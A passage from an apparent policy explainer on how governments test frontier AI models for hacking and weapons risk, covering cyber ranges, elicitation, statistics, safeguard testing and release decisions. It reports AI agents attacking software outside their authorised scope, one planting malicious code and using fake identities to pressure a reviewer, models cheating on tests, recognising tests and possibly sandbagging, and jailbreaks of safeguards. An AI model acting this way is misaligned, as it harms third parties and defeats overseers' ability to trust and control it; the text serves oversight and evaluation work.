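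Ball's objections are much stronger against a duty to get permission than against a duty to give access. A body that tests for hacking and weapons risks doesn't have to judge every use of AI, and lobbyists have less reason to pressure it if it can't block a product. Access without a veto would still be useful, because officials who know what a model can do can warn hospitals and utilities before its release. The best argument for adding a power to block release is that a model might be so dangerous that a month's warning wouldn't be enough. In that rare case, a court order is a better safeguard than an agency's recommendation, provided the judge can act within days and the threshold doesn't require near-certain disaster.

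### Capture, and the NSA's two roles

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. Voluntary testers are vulnerable to it because they could lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. Auditors under the accord depend on the company for their fees. Embedded examiners would have a legal right to be at the company, but they would spend years among its staff and might hope to work for it later. The US nuclear regulator also stations inspectors at the plants it oversees, and it limits how long each one stays at the same plant. AI examiners would need a similar rule, and probably a waiting period before they could take a job at a company they had examined.

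The June order has a different problem, because the NSA's director sets the threshold and the NSA also runs the tests that show which models are above it. If the agency sets the threshold badly, nobody outside the classified system can tell. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may value the abilities it is supposed to worry about. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, as the Congressional Research Service noted. That makes the NSA a likely customer of the companies whose models it reviews.

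The case for the NSA is that few other agencies know as much about hacking, and a civilian body might write tests that a skilled attacker would find unrealistic. The director also has to consult CISA and the National Cyber Director, though they can't overrule him. While participation is voluntary, a mistaken designation does a developer fairly little harm, but Ball worries that it won't stay voluntary. In a comment that Zvi quotes, he warned that classifying the process makes it more likely to become a licensing system in practice, and he preferred mostly unclassified testing by CAISI.

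Under the American AI Security Act, a mistake by the NSA could keep a product off the market, so someone else would need to check its work. The bill partly separates writing the rules from applying them, by having the Commerce Department write the regulations while the NSA does the reviews. The unsigned framework separates them further, because several agencies would agree on the hazard scale and independent examiners would apply it. Congress could also have a small panel of outsiders with security clearances review the threshold every year and publicly report whether it was reasonable, without revealing the tests.

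### Prospects for a law

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so a bill to make testing mandatory would need some Republican support there. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him.

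Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But he also signed an accord stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The steps are internal controls and company-hired auditors, so a law that only codified them would not let the government test a model before its release.

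## Running a national-security evaluation

Once officials have access to a model, they have to pick a particular threat to test for, because they can't test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. They then choose tasks that represent the threat and work out what a score on those tasks implies about it. The NSA keeps its benchmarks classified, so most of the public evidence comes from UK AISI and, to a lesser extent, CAISI. Most of this evidence is about hacking.

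### Choosing the threat and the tasks

A threat scenario is specific enough to test when it describes the attacker, the starting point and the damage. For example, "AI-enabled hacking" is too vague, but testers can work with "a small criminal group that already has a foothold in a company's network uses a model to take over the rest of it." UK AISI argued after its first year that state testers have an advantage here because they can build national-security information into their tests.

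UK AISI uses two kinds of hacking task. In the first, capture-the-flag, the model has to exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag"). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Short tasks are quick to run and score, but most real attacks require many skills in sequence.

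A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and taking it over requires 32 steps. UK AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. A model that got each step right 95 percent of the time and could not retry would finish all 32 steps only 19 percent of the time. Models can retry, so the score also depends on whether they notice their mistakes and recover.

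A range may not test what its designers intended. Cooling Tower, another UK AISI range, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview failed the range in April 2026, getting stuck in the ordinary computer systems before it reached the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can attack such equipment.

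Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, runs its FrontierCyber tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests on real products resemble real attacks more closely, but a failure is harder to interpret because the product may have no exploitable vulnerability.

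### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, which testers need to do because criminals will too. It starts with a version of the model that won't refuse requests. Developers also let UK AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests.

The model also needs a good scaffold, which is the software around it that lets it run commands, read the results and keep notes. With a poor scaffold, a capable model can perform badly on the evaluation.

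Testers then have to set a budget, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached the limit. But to track progress over time, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do, but the fixed limit makes old and new models comparable.

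Officials who want to know how dangerous a model is need results from tests with the higher token limit. On Zero Energy, a harder cyber range that UK AISI built later in 2026, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped that run less than 4 percent of the way through. UK AISI has also found that raising the limit changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving.

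An attacker can also try more than once, unless defenders notice the first attempt and block the rest.

### Comparing the model with people

A score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. UK AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

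The human baseline in this comparison is fairly weak. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. The trend is more robust, since leaving out any single earlier model only changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone. Criminals may achieve more by working with it. A model that gets stuck halfway through a range could still be very useful to a skilled hacker who knows how to get past that point. Measuring this benefit requires a trial in which some people have the model and others don't. UK AISI did not measure it on Zero Energy.

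### Biological and chemical tests

Testers can safely let a model carry out a complete cyberattack on a simulated network. They cannot responsibly let it complete a biological or chemical attack, so they use substitutes, such as questions about scientific knowledge and harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

By December 2025 UK AISI had found that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The laboratory result is more worrying, because a lack of practical skill has long limited what people can do with textbook knowledge. But laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so a government with only a few weeks to test a model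 will depend mostly on knowledge tests.

Tools matter in biology as well. In an early government test, an Anthropic model with specialised biology software matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy. UK AISI has since tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to those tools protects less than it appears to.

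### Testing the safeguards separately

A test with the safeguards off doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the model, so testers also have to attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical" and then separately describes its safeguards.

UK AISI has bypassed every system it has tested, so it measures the effort required, because a pass or fail result would be uninformative. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But that time depends on the testers' methods as well as the safeguards. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that held for hours in 2025 might not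 hold as long against a tester who uses the technique.

Safeguard tests matter much less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. A developer can instead try leaving dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo it.

### What three successes in ten attempts mean

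In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The measured success rate is 30 percent, but with only ten attempts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time, and three or fewer would be about as rare if it were 65 percent.

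In May UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development, had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier checkpoint's rate. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 37 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

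| Model | Range | Finished | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
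| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A result of zero needs the most care, because it is tempting to read it as "the model can't do this". If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the failures don't exclude at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to finish The Last Ones in all ten of its attempts. At 95 percent confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, close to the 30 percent measured for Mythos Preview. To lower that upper limit to 5 percent, testers would need 59 straight failures.

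With so few runs, partial progress is more informative than completions. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Those averages are much better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger than the fact that it completed three runs and Opus 4.6 completed none. Testers can also use optstop, a tool UK AISI has released, which keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise.

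These calculations assume independent attempts under the same conditions, and they can't correct an error that affects every run. In Zero Energy, a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. A thousand more runs would have narrowed the interval without removing that advantage. The interval also depends on which runs are counted. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. UK AISI reasonably left it out, but counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72 to 62 percent.

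If a model failed every task, that would show only that it didn't succeed with those tools, that budget and those testers. A completed task, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), shows that the model can do at least that much. A useful summary for a minister would therefore give the conditions along with the score. In April, it might have read: "With safeguards off, no defenders, a foothold in the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, the model took over a small company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The true rate is probably between 7 and 65 percent, and a larger budget would probably raise it."

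### The tests of Chinese models

CAISI and UK AISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. On 23 July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they used The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, using 41 vulnerabilities from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the results, including those for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

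| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities for which the model achieved the most severe level of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to 45 percent. The strongest US models finished six or seven times.

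The testers disabled the US models' safeguards, so the results are a fair comparison of ability but a poor guide to what a criminal could have used that week. The public versions of the US models had their safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resistance. The practical gap was therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

Both institutes also express the gap in months, and the result depends heavily on which tests they use. CAISI judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models across five fields, including hacking, mathematics and software development. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and cited an independent index that showed a steady gap rather than the widening one CAISI reported. UK AISI tested only hacking and put the best open-weight models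 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

How models compare at hacking depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on UK AISI's short tasks but did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, a cyber range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. UK AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also warned that it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned them for the tests.

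Hacking tests don't cover every danger in a foreign model. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A model with a hidden trigger, like the one that approved forged payslips at the bank, could get unremarkable scores on every test in the table.

### Testing whether a model stays within limits

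A model that can hack won't necessarily do so without permission. In September 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would. It gave them a security task in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

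UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers that would normally block attacks switched off. The environment had no internet connection, and UK AISI had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have pushed it towards unusual methods, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply that said to use its judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack.

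Percentages like these also need the number of runs beside them. Seven successes in 24 runs and 70 in 240 are both 29.2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 51 percent with 24 runs, compared with about 24 to 35 percent with 240.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models the other way round. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be right, because a model can learn restraint in one kind of situation but not in another. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Officials who see only the developer's test, or only one of their own, could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

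### Why a score can mislead

Tests quickly become too easy for new models. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Once models solve nearly every task, a test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. UK AISI's short tasks are close to that point. Even with a 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time.

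Test scores overstate a model's ability if it saw the answers in training. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, but the vulnerabilities were public, so the model might already have seen them or discussions of them. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, so memorization can't explain its whole performance. Government testers can avoid this problem by keeping their tasks secret, provided the developer can't read them during the test.

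Models can also cheat, for example by finding the flag without carrying out the attack. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A cheating model gets credit for an ability it hasn't shown, so someone has to read the transcripts of what the model did before trusting a score.

A model that recognises a test is a bigger problem because it can skew the results in either direction. It may behave better than usual, or it may sandbag, which means performing worse than it can. In April UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of its research history. UK AISI also named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain test of Astra.

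Testers can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's results on easy and hard tasks, reading its written reasoning, or training it briefly on correct solutions to see whether its score jumps suspiciously. UK AISI has compared ten detection methods in an "auditing game", an exercise in which one team hides sandbagging and another looks for it. A government that can access the model only through the developer's servers may be unable to use methods that require further training or access to the model's internals.

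Short deadlines make all of this worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a three-day deadline would leave time for only one such run on each copy of the range. Testers could run many copies at once, but they would have little time to read the transcripts, repair a faulty set-up or repeat a surprising result. They may also be testing a version that the developer will change before release, which could change the results. Two checkpoints that were both called Mythos Preview had noticeably different results.

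Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an attack, and UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. It was harder to attack in that it had no real employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often use to get in.

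Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. This seems fair. The test had no defenders, which is a good reason to doubt that the models would succeed every time against a bank, but a small manufacturer may have no security team to evade.

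### When the test itself does damage

The attack on Hugging Face began as a test, and other tests have also reached real systems. Later in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its hacking evaluations. Help Net Security reported that a misconfiguration had left another company's testing environment connected to the internet.

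UK AISI then had an incident of its own. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

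The overall figure was 10 runs in 122, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so none of them had to escape. According to OpenAI, the agents were told which simulated networks they could attack and that some named systems were off limits, but not how they could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that the outcome was "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. UK AISI partly agrees. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it was too slow to reconsider. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but they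 can't be the whole explanation, because agents went outside the task even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

A private security tester also reported that models had used real systems on the internet without permission, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. These cases weaken the assumption that governments can safely test what a model will do. Testers remove the safeguards and give the model a reason to attack something, so the test environment has to contain the model.

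UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding network controls that limit which outside systems an agent can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI now tests its more capable models in isolated environments with restricted network access. OpenAI says its monitors read Astra's written reasoning during training and evaluation, and can call in security staff to interrupt a dangerous run.

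These precautions make the tests less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models couldn't download tools or look up recent research as a human attacker could. This may have lowered their scores. A simulated internet, like the one in the supply-chain test, lets a model carry out an attack without reaching real people, but every imitation website and invented software developer gives the model another chance to detect that it is being tested.

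## Deciding on release after the test

A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could be dangerous. In the United States, the developer usually decides what to do about it. The government can ask for changes, and in June 2026 it found a way to order them.

### The possible decisions

| Decision | Who can impose it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Release with stronger safeguards | The developer; a government can make this a condition for lifting an order | The developer relaxes the filters as they get better at recognising harmless requests |
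| Early access for trusted partners | The developer, sometimes at the government's request | Partners have had time for repairs, or a version with adequate safeguards is ready |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | The developer; an export order can make them necessary | The ability becomes so common that checking achieves little |
| Delay | The developer; no US agency has a general power to order it | The model passes the developer's own safety test |
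| Suspension after release | The developer; the US Commerce Department, on a disputed legal basis; the European Commission, for the EU market | The government withdraws the order or a court overturns it |

A developer can combine several of these options. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners.

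Executive Order 14409 also favours a staged release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that the order envisages releasing a model to trusted partners after the government's review, instead of immediately to the public. But the order doesn't specify how long this stage should last or which test result should trigger it.

### Claude Mythos Preview: the company's choice

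On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5, but did not release it to the public. The company said it wasn't comfortable releasing the model yet (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what the model could do, but no public evidence suggests that they ordered or requested the restriction.

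Anthropic named 11 other organisations as launch partners: Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the restriction justified, noting that it was meant to give the whole software industry time to prepare. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, so Anthropic's word alone would be weak evidence, but UK AISI's tests that month independently supported its claim.

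Anthropic set no public date for ending the restriction. Nine weeks later it released to the public Fable 5, a newer model with the most dangerous functions blocked. It has kept the less restricted Mythos models for partners.

### The June suspension: a government order

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to it and to Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

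The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It suspended access to both models for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't cause the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. But the company also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

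Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the suspension probably prevented very little hacking. But this account comes from the company that lost the business, and the government has not published its own evidence. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had responded recklessly to the problem and damaged the government's trust, so the dispute may have been as much about Anthropic's conduct as about the jailbreak.

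Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, said that such letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. Skipping that process makes the letters faster to issue but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

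The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described a worldwide requirement on those grounds as unprecedented.

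It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user types a question and gets an answer but does not receive the weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

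Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the export rules for foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

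An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to consider the argument.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to named organisations. Tech Policy Press reported that the terms covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The more dangerous version came back first because the government cared about who would use it. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

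By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and those went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also made broader promises, including early government access to important models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* linked the reversal to these commitments. They are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while two of its main products were under a government order.

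On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because he had planned to release it to everyone. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, *Axios* reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the limited release as "government-mandated", but there is no public order to OpenAI like the one Anthropic received.

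Like De Mooy, the left-leaning Center for American Progress doubts that companies can freely refuse such requests. It concludes that the US now has a de facto licensing system, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants a law under which any such restriction is temporary, the government must disclose it, courts can review it, and Congress can override it.

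### GPT-6 Astra: a company's limits after a government review

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security standards, as its safety framework required. On 1 September it confirmed the critical rating. Under the framework, a model is critical if, for example, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

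OpenAI began releasing Astra a few days later, with its most advanced hacking functions available only to a small group of testers. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to expand access for defenders next, through its Daybreak Blue programme. It gave no date for opening the hacking functions to everyone and may never do so.

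The public version relies on several layers of protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it for hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer from Astra about 59 percent of the time. Separate filters and monitoring might block that answer. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, which helps because a determined attacker usually has to keep trying.

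OpenAI submitted Astra for government review, but it has presented the delay and the limits as its own decisions. No government request or order to limit the model is public. Because the review framework is secret, outsiders can't rule out a private request.

A company's own framework can delay a model's release even when no law requires it. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the published tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient, while counting on revenue from defensive cybersecurity sales. OpenAI could also change the framework before releasing its next model.

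### Choosing the trusted partners

Under the June order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). That purpose could justify admitting thousands of organisations, so someone has to choose which ones get access.

Companies that make widely used software are the strongest candidates for access, because one repair by the maker of an operating system protects all its customers. Anthropic's launch partners fit this reasoning, as they included no hospital or water utility. But a software maker can't repair a power company's badly configured network, so infrastructure operators need access too, particularly those with unusual systems that no supplier will examine.

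The order does not include a full list of the security measures partners must have, and the companies have not published one. The order's protections against leaks and disloyal insiders apply to the government's own access. A sensible minimum for partners would be a short list of named users, strong authentication, an isolated place to run the model, and logs that the developer can inspect. Partners should also show that they can fix the weaknesses they find in their own systems, since an organisation with no engineers could only list them.

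Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and a commitment to continued cooperation in return. Foreign organisations face an extra obstacle. When some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its international partners.

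Direct access would help few small hospitals and utilities. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run with UK AISI's 100-million-token budget would cost $2,500 to $12,500 before any discount, and a hospital would still need someone to interpret the results. It also can't rewrite the medical records software it rents, so it would gain more if the software's maker had access and sent it a patch. CISA, an ISAC or a shared security contractor could use the model to check the hospital's own network, paid for by the developers' credits or the government. The June order gives CISA part of this job without new funding.

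Choosing who gets early access to a model creates a risk of favouritism, because early access is a commercial advantage as well as a defence. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can use it for much more than finding vulnerabilities. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* calls the undefined criteria for access a significant competitive consideration. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical political example, in which the government secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses its Democratic counterpart. Nobody outside the arrangement would know if this happened.

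The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) called for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function. An applicant might qualify, for example, because it maintains software that many hospitals use, whatever its size or relations with the White House. The federation also wants federally funded research centres to independently assess the government's standards for testing models. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and many already have secure facilities. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

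Officials have good reasons to keep some discretion. A criminal group could set up a company that satisfies a published checklist. Thieves could use a list of partners' names to choose which accounts to steal. Officials may also have secret information about an applicant, and in an emergency they may need to admit an organisation that fits no category.

These reasons support hiding some names and security findings, but not the general criteria. The government could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each sector, explain rejections to applicants where secrecy allows, and have an inspector general check the exceptions. Partners should have access only for defensive work until the public release, so that they can't use their early start against competitors.

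### What a 30-day head start is worth

Executive Order 14409 gives the government 30 days for its review, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware. Banks and software makers get early access after that, for periods that have varied widely. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Fable 5 came out, while OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for about two weeks before its general release.

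If partners do get 30 days, measurements from before these models suggest that many software makers will have time to write a patch but most of their customers won't have time to install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a vulnerability in 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Mandiant's average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and most are never exploited.

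The next table applies those speeds to a hypothetical case in which a software maker gets a model on 1 October and needs three weeks to fix a vulnerability.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The software maker gets the model |
| 5 October | It finds the vulnerability |
| 26 October | It publishes a patch |
| 31 October | The public gets the model; attackers start exploiting the vulnerability on unpatched systems |
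| 20 December | Half the customers have installed the patch |

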